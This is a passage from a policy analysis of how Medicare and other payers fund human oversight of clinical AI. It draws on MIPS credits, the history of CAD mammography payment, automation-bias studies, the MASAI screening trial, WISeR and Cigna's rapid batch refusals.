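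The proposed description didn't list required elements for the policy or specify who should do the monitoring. For improvement activities in general, MDinteractive's *2026 MIPS Improvement Activities* suggests keeping records of dates, staff, workflows and progress towards goals. Clinicians attest to the activity themselves and keep the documents in case of an audit. They need to do it for only 90 consecutive days a year, and a group can claim it if half its clinicians took part. A policy that ended in April could therefore earn the whole year's credit, even if a faulty software update arrived in May.

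### What the credit is worth

Most larger practices reporting through traditional MIPS must complete two activities, each effectively worth 7.5 points. Small practices need only one to get all 15 points, and no practice gets additional points for extra activities.

A score of 75 leaves fees unchanged. HFMA's *Physician Fee Schedule Proposed Rule for 2027 Summary Part III* (2026), from an association of healthcare finance managers, gives a possible range of 9% below to 9% above normal fees. Actual bonuses are much smaller because penalties have to fund them. For the proposed rule, CMS estimated a median bonus of 0.83%, a median penalty of 2.62% and about $330 million redistributed in total.

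The table estimates what an AI activity adds per $100,000 of Medicare billing. It assumes that penalties rise in a straight line from nothing at 75 points to 9% at zero points, and that a score of 87.5 earns the median bonus.

| Practice | Points added by the AI activity | Value per $100,000 billed |
|---|---|---|
| Already has enough other activities | 0 | $0 |
| Larger practice, rising from 80 to 87.5 | 7.5 | $498 |
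| Larger practice, rising from 67.5 to 75 | 7.5 | $900 |
| Small practice, rising from 60 to 75 | 15 | $1,800 |

A group that bills Medicare $2 million a year would gain about $10,000 in the second row and $18,000 in the third. That would easily cover adding a field to a database and writing two protocols, but not the $60,000 monitoring programme in the earlier example. The credit also grows with the group's Medicare billing, not with its use of AI, so a group that monitors 12 programs earns no more than a similar group that monitors one.

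The first row probably describes many practices. CMS expected about 87% of clinicians to receive a bonus, which suggests that most already know how to collect their points. They can also choose an easier activity from the 2026 list, such as helping to test CMS's website for the programme, which earns the same points as the AI safety activity.

Some clinicians can't use the credit. CMS estimated that 517,800 to 530,900 clinicians would be excluded from MIPS based on 2026 performance because they take part in advanced payment models, which adjust their income in other ways.

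### After traditional MIPS

CMS will end the traditional version of MIPS after 2030, two years later than it proposed in July. Most clinicians still in the programme will then report through MIPS Value Pathways, which offer shorter lists of measures for a specialty or condition. CMS says these pathways already cover about 98% of clinicians.

The AI activities could survive this change, since the ACR expects revisions to improvement activities in general to carry over into the pathways. But clinicians will be able to choose an AI activity only if their pathway lists it. Every clinician in a pathway needs just one activity, so AI oversight would earn a large practice 15 points instead of 7.5, but the practice would have to choose it over every other activity on the list.

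CMS also revises the list often, and it removed 11 activities for 2027. In the same rule, the agency dropped a separate MIPS measure on security risk analysis, although federal privacy law may still require the analysis. If CMS removed the AI monitoring activity, a practice that monitors AI only for MIPS points might have no similar legal duty to continue.

### Codes for supervising AI

PHTI's participants suggested a billing code for supervising AI, which would link payment more closely to case review. The closest models are the remote patient monitoring codes, which pay for time spent using data from home devices to manage patients, and the $30 co-management fee in ACCESS.

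A supervision code could pay for each case or for time. With a fee per case, a careful review and a glance would produce the same claim. A code with a ten-minute minimum would make a glance harder to bill, but it wouldn't cover two-minute reviews unless a clinician could add up several for the same patient. It could also encourage slow work. Medicare's contractors would normally check either kind of claim against the patient's record, and could refuse or recover payment if the record didn't support it.

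Monitoring is harder to bill for this way because Medicare's physician fees are for services to individual patients. If an analyst compares a program's error rate across 5,000 patients before and after an update, there is no obvious patient to name on the claim. Medicare could add a small amount to each of the 5,000 fees, but it would then need other proof that the analyst did the work.

A new CPT code would also have to go through the AMA's coding panel and its committee on code values. In July, CMS asked whether there were more objective alternatives to both, citing concern that many specialty societies involved in valuing codes have a financial stake in the result. CMS could avoid the panel by creating a code in the set it maintains itself.

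In the same proposed rule, CMS asked how AI had changed the time and intensity of primary care, and what clinicians did with any time they saved. The answers could weaken the case for a supervision code. If a program saves four minutes on a visit and checking its output takes one, CMS may conclude that it should pay less for the visit, even though checking is real work.

### Coverage only while hospitals collect data

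Medicare sometimes covers a service only for patients whose doctors supply data on it, an arrangement called coverage with evidence development. One example is amyloid PET, a brain scan that detects protein deposits associated with Alzheimer's disease. From 2013, Medicare paid scanning centres for one such scan per patient, and only within an approved study.

The largest study, IDEAS, enrolled more than 16,000 patients in its first phase. Specialists recorded their plans for each patient before the scan and again about three months afterwards. Among the 11,409 patients with complete data, plans changed for 60.2% of those with mild cognitive impairment and 63.5% of those with dementia. But a new plan may not help the patient. A second analysis compared people who had the scan with similar people who had not. About 24% of those scanned and 25% of those not scanned went into hospital within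 a year, a difference well short of the study's goal of a 10% relative reduction.

CMS ended the requirement in October 2023 and left coverage decisions to its regional contractors. By then, doctors were using the scan to decide who could receive new Alzheimer's drugs, and the limit of one scan per patient had become an obstacle. Over ten years, the requirement had produced data on thousands of patients but no clear proof that scanning kept people out of hospital.

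MedPAC's 2024 suggestion would apply this approach to software for which the evidence is unclear. It would buy a form of monitoring, because Medicare would pay only for patients in the study and the study's organisers would check the data. In IDEAS, Medicare paid for the scans but not for running the study, so an AI version would also need someone to fund the analysis.

A vendor may update its software several times during a study, so the results for one version may not apply to the next. Average results could also hide a fault at one hospital unless the researchers analyse each site separately. The financial reason to keep sending data ends when the study does.

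### Japan's add-on for managing AI

Japan's national fee schedule pays hospitals for managing AI, whether or not they use it on a particular scan. In 2022 the government raised the highest level of an add-on for managing diagnostic imaging from 300 points (¥3,000) to 340 points (¥3,400). To qualify, a hospital had to manage its AI image-reading software safely under guidelines from the relevant professional society. This level was open only to large, advanced hospitals, which also had to meet requirements for radiology staffing and prompt reporting.

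At a busy hospital with 3,000 eligible payments a month, the extra ¥400 brings in ¥14.4 million a year, which can support a team. The hospital earns nothing more by running the software on additional scans of the same kind, so this arrangement avoids some of the overuse that MedPAC fears from separate payment.

The hospital declares to a regional office of the health ministry that it meets the requirements. The office can inspect it, and a hospital that doesn't qualify can lose the add-on and have to repay money. The payment therefore supports local management and monitoring, but it doesn't depend on how many of the software's errors the hospital finds. The scheme did not cover smaller hospitals, which have fewer scans to spread the cost of a team across.

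### Germany's temporary listing

Germany pays for "digital health applications" if a doctor prescribes them or the patient's insurer approves them. Most are apps and web programs that patients use themselves. Few depend on AI the way image-reading software does, but the rules show how a payer can require evidence after it starts paying.

A manufacturer with promising data but no proof of benefit can apply to list its app in the directory temporarily. The federal medicines and devices agency normally gives the manufacturer 12 months to complete a study, with a possible extension of up to another 12. Public insurers pay for the app in the meantime. The app can stay listed if the study succeeds, but if it fails, the agency removes the app and insurers stop covering new prescriptions.

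Nearly 70 apps had entered the directory by the end of 2024, but only about a dozen had proved their benefit when they entered. Around ten had left, some because they failed to prove a benefit and others for commercial reasons. Removal is a much stronger penalty than losing 7.5 points in MIPS.

The insurers carry much of the risk. A manufacturer can largely set its own price for the first year. By 2024 that price averaged more than €500, while negotiated prices averaged a little over €200. Insurers don't get the first year's money back if the app later fails.

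Under a 2024 law, at least 20% of an app's negotiated price must depend on continuing measurement of its performance from 2026, using data such as how long patients use it and how they rate their health. For an app priced at €220, that is at least €44. This gives the manufacturer a reason to monitor all its users, but a patient can use an app every day without getting better. Neither the temporary listing nor the new pricing pays a doctor to check what an app tells an individual patient.

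### Does the money buy paperwork?

One objection to paying for oversight is that providers will produce whatever documents the payer asks for without changing how they check. MIPS partly supports this objection because a clinician can attest to an activity, store the protocols and never be audited. HCC Buddy points out that a practice whose coders already sample AI-written notes could use the same log as evidence for the new activity. That work is useful, but Medicare would be rewarding the practice for something it already did.

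The ACR wants the health department to encourage "auditable building blocks", such as continuing monitoring and a list of the algorithms in use. The ACR's own programme for recognising practices that use AI still relies on attestation, although the ACR is working towards accreditation.

An audit deters false claims only if the expected penalty exceeds the savings from skipping the work. Suppose a clinic can earn an $18,000 credit by having an ophthalmologist reread 100 patients' retinal photographs, at $20 per patient. A clinic that claims the credit without doing the rereadings saves $2,000. If Medicare audits one clinic in 50 and takes back the credit from those it catches, the expected penalty is only $360. Medicare would have to audit one clinic in nine, or raise the penalty to $100,000, to remove the gain from cheating.

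Audits can't make up for a credit that is too small. If proper monitoring costs $60,000 and the credit is $18,000, a perfect audit would stop clinics from claiming the credit falsely, but it wouldn't lead many of them to start monitoring.

Requiring data can make cheating harder. Medicare could choose the 100 photographs at random and ask for the ophthalmologist's grade on each, recorded before the ophthalmologist sees the program's grade. If most clinics disagreed with the program on about four photographs and one clinic never disagreed, an auditor would have reason to check that clinic. The grades are better evidence than a signed policy, and they would also help show whether the program was getting worse. But someone has to collect and analyse them, and CMS officials have said they want less reporting.

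A stronger version would pay the ordinary fee only if the clinic supplied the data. The retinal clinic would then risk losing $46.76 per patient by skipping the check, and Medicare wouldn't need new money. However, a clinic that screens 400 patients a year collects only $18,704, so it would presumably stop screening if meeting the condition cost $20,000. It could probably continue if a shared service analysed the data for $2,000.

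## Does payment decide what stays in use? Mammography software and billing data

Medicare has only just begun to reward AI monitoring, so there is little evidence yet of what happens when such a reward ends. But Medicare paid extra for an older kind of software, computer-aided detection (CAD), for about 15 years and then stopped. CAD analyses a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and marks areas that might be cancer. The radiologist then decides whether any of them needs a closer look.

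### How CAD spread

The FDA approved CAD for mammograms in 1998, after promising results on test sets of images. Three years later, radiologists were using it for less than 5% of American screening mammograms.

In 2000 Congress passed a law requiring Medicare to pay extra when a provider used CAD. According to the Federal Register (2016), the requirement covered only mammograms taken between April and December 2001, but CMS chose to keep paying afterwards. AuntMinnie's *U.S. increases CAD reimbursement* (2003) reported that the payment from March 2003 was $19.13 per mammogram, with $15.82 for the technical component and $3.31 for the radiologist's interpretation. A clinic that screened 5,000 Medicare patients a year could collect an extra $95,650 a year by using CAD.

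Use then grew quickly. *How widely is computer-aided detection used in screening and diagnostic mammography?* (2010) gives counts from Medicare claims. Between 2004 and 2008, the number of screening mammograms rose by only 2%, to 5.8 million, but the number read with CAD rose by 91%, to 4.3 million. The share of screening mammograms read with CAD rose from 39% to 74%.

The timing suggests the payment drove the growth, but clinics were also replacing film with digital equipment in those years. CAD needs a digital image, so a clinic that had already bought a digital machine could add the software more easily. The law that created the CAD payment also required higher payments for digital mammograms. These overlapping changes make it hard to tell how many clinics would have bought CAD without the $19.13 payment.

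### What CAD did for accuracy

The best American evidence on accuracy comes from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a federally funded network that links mammogram records to cancer registries. Its researchers could check which women were diagnosed with cancer within a year of screening.

Their 2007 analysis covered 429,345 mammograms taken at 43 facilities in three states between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the facilities installed CAD during that time, so the researchers could compare their results before and after installation. Their 2015 analysis covered 625,625 digital mammograms that 271 radiologists read between 2003 and 2009. The radiologists used CAD for about four-fifths of those mammograms.

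| Measure | 2007 analysis: before CAD | 2007 analysis: after CAD | 2015 analysis: without CAD | 2015 analysis: with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of women with cancer whose mammogram the radiologist flagged (sensitivity) | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Share of women without cancer whom the radiologist cleared (specificity) | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
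| Share of mammograms that led to a recall | 10.1% | 13.2% | 9.1% | 8.7% |

In the 2007 analysis, radiologists using CAD recalled about three more women per hundred, and biopsies rose by about 20%, but the number of cancers found hardly changed. Sensitivity was higher with CAD, but the difference could easily be due to chance, because only 156 of the women screened with CAD had cancer. The seven facilities had chosen to install CAD, and before that they had been recalling fewer women than the other 36. Some of the increase in recalls might have been a drift back towards the average, although their recall rates ended up well above it.

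The 2015 analysis is stronger evidence because it is larger and covers digital mammograms. Its results didn't change when the researchers left out each radiologist's first year with CAD. The 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and some without it flagged a smaller share of cancers with it (83.3%) than without it (89.6%). The researchers urged caution about this result because it came from a subgroup. But in an earlier experiment, radiologists were less likely to report some visible abnormalities when the software had failed to mark them, which suggests how CAD might do harm.

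CAD led radiologists to find more ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells still confined to a milk duct. The 2015 figures were 1.2 cases per 1,000 mammograms with CAD and 0.9 without. Some of the additional women diagnosed may have benefited from early treatment, while others would never have developed a dangerous cancer.

By 2015, CAD cost the United States more than $400 million a year. A study reported in The ASCO Post attributed about $279 million of Medicare spending over several years to CAD. Add-on fees made up $163 million of that, and most of the rest went to follow-up procedures and DCIS treatment.

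Like the useless review in the earlier model, CAD could bring a clinic a profit whether or not it found any more cancers.

### What remained after the payment ended

By 2015, Medicare's payment for CAD had fallen to roughly $7 per mammogram, although many private insurers still paid more than $20. John Keen of Cook County Hospital and his colleagues expected use to fall because of the consortium's results. They checked facilities on a federal list of certified providers by phone and online. Radiology Business reports that 91.4% of digital facilities used CAD in 2008, 90.2% in 2011 and 92.3% in 2016. Use stayed about the same despite a cut of more than 60% in Medicare's payment and repeated evidence that CAD didn't help.

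Separate billing ended in 2017, when Medicare adopted new descriptions for its mammogram codes. HHS quotes one as "including CAD when performed", so a clinic now receives the same amount with or without CAD. Some accounts, such as UCLA Health's *Jonsson Comprehensive Cancer Center researcher urges caution*, date the change to 2018, probably because Medicare kept its old code numbers for another year.

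CMS continued to pay for the physician work of CAD by adding it to the work value of every mammogram, including those read without CAD. It left the practice expense values for digital mammograms unchanged, apparently without adding anything for CAD's equipment. Kaiser Permanente's *Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) for Mammography* (2016) describes a policy for commercial members in Washington State, under which the insurer refused separate payment for CAD until 2017 and then covered it because the new mammogram code included it.

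There seems to be no published count of CAD use after 2017 comparable with Keen's. The nearest evidence is a sales figure from iCAD, which sells the software. The company told investors that its mammography software business grew by more than 50% in 2017, the first year without the add-on. This growth suggests that demand did not collapse, but iCAD also launched a product for 3D mammograms that year, and clinics may have been buying it for other reasons.

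Some clinics later replaced CAD with newer AI. AuntMinnie's *Switching from CAD to AI improves performance of screening DBT* describes a centre that had done so by 2020. AuntMinnie's *AI tools may not meet breast radiologists' expectations in practice* reports that about 47% of 215 breast radiologists surveyed had implemented AI for detecting breast cancer. Medicare generally doesn't pay separately for such software. Surveys like this may overstate use, because radiologists interested in AI are more likely to reply. Another survey of the same professional society, *Assessing Artificial Intelligence in Breast Imaging* (2026), had a response rate of only 7.2%.

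Software that marks mammograms seems to have stayed in use after its separate payment ended, though often as a different product. Cost may be one reason. CMS's 2016 equipment list describes the CAD licence as a one-time fee, so a clinic that had already bought CAD would save little by switching it off, apart from the time radiologists spent dismissing false marks.

Fear of lawsuits may be another reason. MedImaging reports Keen's view that a court may consider CAD part of the standard of care. A radiologist who stopped using it and then missed a cancer might have to explain the decision to stop. CAD may also have saved radiologists some time searching for faint calcium deposits, and under fee-for-service the additional recalls brought in revenue. These reasons are all plausible, but little research has compared their importance. Masud, Al-Rei and Lokker (2019), in *Computer-Aided Detection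 for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings*, note that researchers have often studied CAD's accuracy but largely overlooked how clinics put it into practice.

Human review differs from CAD because a clinic saves money each time it skips a review. CAD's continued use is therefore weak evidence that human review would continue if payment for it ended.

### One reader with software, or two readers

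European guidelines call for two breast radiologists to read each mammogram independently (Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2012, *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*). Organised screening programmes in Europe plan and fund the second reading as part of the service. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads the mammogram, but about half of the facilities in the consortium's 2007 analysis reported that more than one radiologist sometimes read a screening mammogram.

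In 2003, Medicare paid an extra $19.13 when a clinic used computer-aided detection (CAD) software on a screening mammogram, but nothing extra when a second radiologist read it. A clinic that wanted a second radiologist's reading had to cover the cost. At $200 an hour, $19.13 would have bought nearly six minutes of a radiologist's time.

In Europe, CAD had to compete with the second reader. In *Single Reading with Computer-Aided Detection for Screening Mammography*, Gilbert, Astley and colleagues (2008) tested in Britain whether one reader with CAD could match two readers. They randomly assigned 31,057 women and found that the two methods detected cancer at virtually the same rate. An American clinic didn't need a result like that to justify buying CAD, because it wasn't giving up a second reader.

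The British result is hard to reconcile with the American ones. Two readers find more small cancers than one, so if one reader with CAD can match two, CAD should help a single reader, but American radiologists found no more cancers with it. Readers in the trial may have used the software more carefully than busy radiologists elsewhere, or British and American readers may have differed in training or in how readily they recalled women. Payment might affect how carefully radiologists use CAD, but neither the trial nor the consortium's analyses tested that.

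Payment probably explains part of the difference between the two systems, but other explanations are at least as plausible. A screening programme can set one reading rule for all its clinics and schedule radiologists to follow it, while American facilities mostly make their own arrangements. European programmes also started with two radiologists reading each mammogram, so one that wanted to rely on CAD had to defend removing a reader. American clinics started with one and had to find another if they wanted double reading. Fear of lawsuits and the supply of breast radiologists could matter too.

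A comparison within the United States could help separate these explanations. Health systems that receive capitation and run their own screening clinics don't depend on a fee for each reading. If they used second readers much more often than fee-for-service clinics in the same cities, payment would look like a major cause. Otherwise, the rules and habits of organised screening would be a better explanation. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

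### Claims for newer AI

Billing records can show whether newer AI follows the same pattern as CAD. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims*, made the first large attempt to measure how often clinicians used such tools after the FDA authorised them. They searched about 11 billion claims from January 2018 to June 2023 for 16 AI procedures, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Rapid growth of medical artificial intelligence technology usage identified from insurance claims*. Only two uses, coronary artery disease and diabetic retinopathy, had more than 10,000 claims.

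All 16 procedures had billing codes, but most were hardly used. Medicare pays for the two leading uses, and supporters of separate payment see this as confirmation that AI spreads when it brings a financial return. A code doesn't always come with reliable payment, so some of the 16 may have failed for lack of money. But MedPAC's 2022 figures show that hospitals hardly used several programs that Medicare did pay for separately.

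Wu and colleagues also found that AI use was much more likely in higher-income zip codes, metropolitan areas and places with academic medical centres. A billing code is available to clinics everywhere, so its existence can't explain these differences. Richer clinics may find it easier to pay for software before it brings in revenue, and academic centres may have more staff to install it.

The retinal code, 92229, is a good test because it has a national price and the software needs no physician. *AI imaging helps enhance early diabetic retinopathy detection and improve patient outcomes* (Sylvia, 2024) reports on a study that searched a database of more than 107 million patients for the code and found slow uptake. The researchers thought clinics might need help fitting the software into their routines, according to *Study examines the use of AI-based detection of diabetic retinopathy* (Ophthalmology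 Times). Even if the fee covers the costs, a primary care clinic still has to find space for a camera, train someone to use it, and arrange appointments with an eye doctor for patients who need one.

Medicare claims show a wider range of tools in use. Manatt's *AI-Enabled Care Is on the Rise for Medicare Beneficiaries* covers traditional Medicare and Medicare Advantage from 2018 to 2023. A code for AI analysis of electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) ranked second, with almost 40,000 patients.

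These studies all start from a list of billing codes, so they miss unbilled use and are poor tests of whether AI needs payment. In *Artificial intelligence enabled medical devices* (2026), the data company Serif Health examined 48 codes and acknowledged that much clinical AI is part of broader workflows or can't be billed separately. Examples include breast-imaging AI and the retinal program when clinics use it only to raise their quality scores.

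Clinics also choose codes for financial reasons. Before the AI code existed, Medicare paid about $16 for a staff review of remote retinal photographs and $37 for a physician's reading. Retinal Physician reports that many practices instead billed a general retinal photography code, which paid about $52. Anyone counting only the two remote codes would have missed those patients. The retinal codes were still causing confusion in May 2026, when CPT Assistant's *Coding Clarification* (2026) answered questions about when to use each one.

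The same retinal claims are some evidence against a simple link between payment and use. Remote retinal imaging by clinicians outside eye care nearly tripled between 2011 and 2020, from 11,603 encounters to 33,392, while insurance coverage for it declined. Use might have grown faster with better coverage, but many clinics evidently had other reasons to offer the service.

### Adoption and useful oversight

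Most of this evidence concerns whether payment leads clinics to adopt software, which is a separate question from whether it preserves useful oversight. CAD's growth after 2001 and the claims for coronary and retinal AI suggest that payment helps adoption, but the idle codes suggest that it isn't enough. None of the claims studies measured whether anyone checked the software's results, tested it locally or monitored it.

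The history of CAD bears more directly on oversight, because Medicare was paying for a check on the radiologist's reading. The payment probably helped make that check routine, but the check didn't help radiologists find more cancers. Medicare also paid radiologists $3.31 for work related to CAD, which in principle included considering the software's marks. But neither the claims nor Keen's survey shows whether radiologists considered the marks, and what happened to that work after 2017 is unknown.

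Federal law also requires each mammography facility to keep a database of its recall rate, missed cancers and false alarms, and the equipment list in the Federal Register includes the software for it. A facility can't drop this monitoring to save money, whatever Medicare pays. But the database may not show whether a tool works. A clinic that reads 5,000 screening mammograms a year finds about 20 cancers, far too few to measure a small change in sensitivity. The consortium's researchers estimated in 2007 that measuring CAD's effect on sensitivity reliably would take about 750,000 mammograms, or 150 years of that clinic's work. A change in recalls would be easier to notice. If the clinic's recall rate rose from 10.1% to 13.2%, as the rate did at the seven facilities, it would recall 155 more women a year.

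Before-and-after comparisons are weak evidence of how payment affects use, because other things change at the same time. Digital equipment spread in the early years of payment for CAD, and 3D mammograms were spreading when that payment ended. Medicare also changed its rules nationwide at once, so no similar clinics stayed on the old rules for comparison.

Differences between regions could provide a better test of adoption. Before Medicare set a national price for the retinal code, its regional contractors paid different amounts. The American Academy of Ophthalmology's *Medicare carrier underprices new AI screening code* reports that several contractors chose $54.51, while the contractor for Kentucky and Ohio set a lower price. If clinics in those two states adopted the software more slowly than similar clinics in neighboring states, and caught up once the price became national, that would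 be decent evidence that payment mattered. Researchers would need to count uses from vendors' records, since clinics with a low fee might use the software without billing for it. A study of AI retinal screening across many databases from 2021 to 2024, described in an OHDSI protocol, could supply part of the data.

Testing how payment affects oversight would require more than claims data. Medicare could pay for case review at a randomly chosen half of the clinics using a program, stop after two years, and follow both groups for another two. Researchers would need logs of how long reviewers spent on each case and how often they overruled the program. They would also need to insert some cases with known errors to see whether reviewers caught them. If paid clinics reviewed more cases but missed just as many of the errors, the extra reviews would have been a formality. If they caught more errors,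 and then caught fewer once the payment stopped, that would be strong evidence that payment preserves useful review.

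## Does paid human review catch errors?

Nobody seems to have run a trial like that, so doctors and officials are still arguing about how much human review is worth. Fierce Healthcare reports a tense exchange at an industry event where CMS officials described their plans for AI. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, said that AI should meet the same standards of evidence as other care. Jesse Ehrenfeld, a former AMA president who now works for the AI company Aidoc, gave the example of patients who come in for a refill with a new tremor. A doctor in the room can see that the refill may no longer be safe, but an automated system may never receive that information. Laura Adams of the National Academy of Medicine argued that having a physician review every AI decision could delay care, particularly in tasks such as image analysis where AI already does well. She wanted to find out when a clinician's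 involvement improves results and when it hinders them.

Whyte's standard should apply to the reviewer as well as the software. Ehrenfeld's example is a good argument for seeing the patient, but a weaker one for having a doctor approve refills on a screen, because that doctor wouldn't see the tremor either.

### What reviewers do when the AI is wrong

In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues published an experiment on this question in the journal *Radiology*. They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms for signs of cancer, and showed them a suggested grade for each one that supposedly came from AI. The researchers had made 12 of the suggestions wrong.

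| Radiologists | Correct grade when the suggestion was right | Correct grade when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Even the very experienced radiologists gave the right grade less than half the time when the software's suggestion was wrong. A wrong grade isn't always a missed cancer, and these were test images with no patient waiting for the result. Still, the experiment measures whether reviewers disagree with the software when it is wrong, which is what a payer would want them to do in case review.

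Newer studies have found the same effect with other kinds of AI. In 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Those who saw only sound advice scored 84.9%, while those who saw deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. The study had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the training helped, but the training didn't eliminate the effect.

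Emely Rosbach and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology specialists to estimate the share of tumour cells in images, once alone and once with AI. They did better overall with AI, but the researchers calculated that in 7% of cases a specialist gave up a correct estimate for the AI's wrong one. Time pressure didn't make this more common, although it seemed to make the resulting errors worse.

Reviewers may also lose skill as they get used to AI. Four Polish centres introduced software in late 2021 that highlights possible polyps during a colonoscopy. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors there performed without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% of 795 procedures to 22.4% of 648. The study wasn't randomised, so a change in the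 patients or the workload could explain some of the fall. If the effect is real, reviewers at a clinic that relies on AI for years may lose the ability to do the work they are supposed to check.

### Choosing which cases get a second reader

These experiments don't show that AI makes care worse overall. If the software is wrong in one case in 100, doctors who follow most of its errors can still do better on average than doctors without it. The best evidence on the overall effect comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening that also tested a cheaper way to use human readers.

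*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the full results of a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening or screening with AI. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the low-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones.

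| Result | AI group | Standard group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers diagnosed later, in the two years after screening | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The second row shows "interval" cancers, the best available sign of what screening missed. The trial was designed to test whether the AI group's rate was at most 20% higher than the standard group's. It was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the AI group passed. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents the 12% as a reduction, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

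Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Standard screening may have caught some of the other 65 at the next round, and some may never have caused harm. Later rounds should help to separate these explanations.

Radiologists in the AI group had 44% less reading to do, according to the trial's interim results. A fee for a second reading of every mammogram would therefore have paid for many readings that the AI group did without. This supports Adams's view that reviewing everything can be wasteful, but it doesn't support removing the reviewer, since at least one radiologist still read every mammogram. The AI group also had the software's marks, which may have made up for some of the missing second readings. The trial used only one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced.

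### A reviewer whose employer gains from a refusal

In Medicare's WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) programme, clinicians check AI-assisted decisions for technology companies that are paid only for refusals. According to CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), the programme covers six states and runs from January 2026 to the end of 2031. The companies decide whether certain treatments meet Medicare's existing coverage rules. A doctor can ask for a decision before treating the patient, or treat first and have the company review the claim before Medicare pays it.

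According to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, the company receives a share of the spending it prevents. It earns nothing for an approval. An appropriately licensed clinician must review every refusal of an advance request and every claim submitted without such a request.

CMS has several safeguards. The company loses its payment if a resubmission or appeal overturns the refusal. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like, at the company's expense, and the company can be paid only once per patient for a given service. CMS also audits decisions, pays less to companies that are inaccurate or slow to respond, and can remove a company from the programme.

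These penalties may be too small. EFF, a digital rights group that sued CMS for records about WISeR, found that low quality scores reduce payment by only 5–10%. In a made-up example, a company earns $500 per refusal and correctly refuses 300 requests, for $150,000. If it wrongly refuses another 60 and only 10 of those are overturned, it is paid for 350 refusals and earns $157,500 even after a 10% penalty. A clinician's signature therefore isn't enough, because a clinician who stops a wrong refusal costs their employer money unless the doctor or patient would have fought it.

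Two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, according to EFF. One of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved, and CMS required it to produce a plan to correct its performance. High refusal rates don't prove error, because CMS chose services it considers prone to waste. The share of refusals that doctors and patients get overturned would be better evidence, though it would miss the people who gave up.

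Some evidence from WISeR also supports Adams's concern about delay. CMS says companies should respond within 72 hours, but its records include a request that went unanswered for 83 days. The Office of Senator Cantwell reports that patients at 16 hospitals in Washington State waited two to four times longer for procedures the programme covers. But unfinished software and technical failures caused some of the delays, so it's unclear how much the clinicians' reviews contributed. One company, Innovaccer, told CMS that its software wasn't ready and that it would start by approving every request automatically.

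### Signing in seconds

A required review can also take almost no time. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. An algorithm flagged claims whose diagnosis wasn't one Cigna accepted for the test or treatment, and the doctors signed the refusals in batches. Cigna replied that the process sped up payment of routine claims and didn't deny anyone care, because patients had already received the treatment.

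At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 reviews take 100 hours. At two minutes each, they would take 10,000 hours and cost $2 million at $200 an hour.

Members of a congressional committee asked Cigna for documents, and patients sued. In 2025 a federal judge allowed part of the case to go ahead. A California law that took effect that year bars insurers from leaving refusals based on medical necessity to AI alone. A physician or another qualified professional must make the decision, but the law sets no minimum time for the review.

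### Paying by the minute

Medicare sets minimum times for remote patient monitoring, in which patients use devices at home to send readings such as blood pressure to a clinic. It pays separately for setting up the device and teaching the patient to use it, for supplying the device, and for using the readings to manage treatment. The billing codes for managing treatment originally required at least 20 minutes a month, and a newer one requires 10.

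Payments for remote monitoring grew from $15 million in 2019 to $311 million in 2022. In 2024, the inspector general of the federal health department reported that about 43% of patients with remote monitoring had not received all three parts of the service. The inspectors worked from billing records, so they may have missed parts that clinics provided without billing for them. Some patients also may not have needed to be taught to use the device. But they also found that Medicare often couldn't tell who had ordered the monitoring or what kind of data the device collected. Medicare can hardly judge whether 20 minutes spent reviewing a patient's readings was useful if it doesn't know whether they were blood pressure or weight.

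Many practices hire outside companies to do the monitoring. CMS decided to stop paying for these companies' services from January 2027. Vaidya (2026), in *CMS postpones RPM payment halt for 2 years*, reports that CMS has delayed the change until January 2029 after protests from the virtual care industry. The change might bring whoever watches the readings closer to the patient's doctor, but a practice's own staff can also log minutes without paying much attention.

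### Utah's prescription renewals

In Utah, a state contract sets the amount of human review, and no Medicare code covers that review. Since January 2026, the company Doctronic has used AI to renew existing prescriptions there under an agreement that temporarily waives some state rules. The AI checks the patient's identity and prescription, asks about symptoms, side effects and other drugs, and either recommends a renewal or refers the case to a doctor. It can't prescribe a new drug or renew a controlled one.

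The safety plan in Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) reduces review in stages:

| Stage | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone later | 5–10% of renewals each month |

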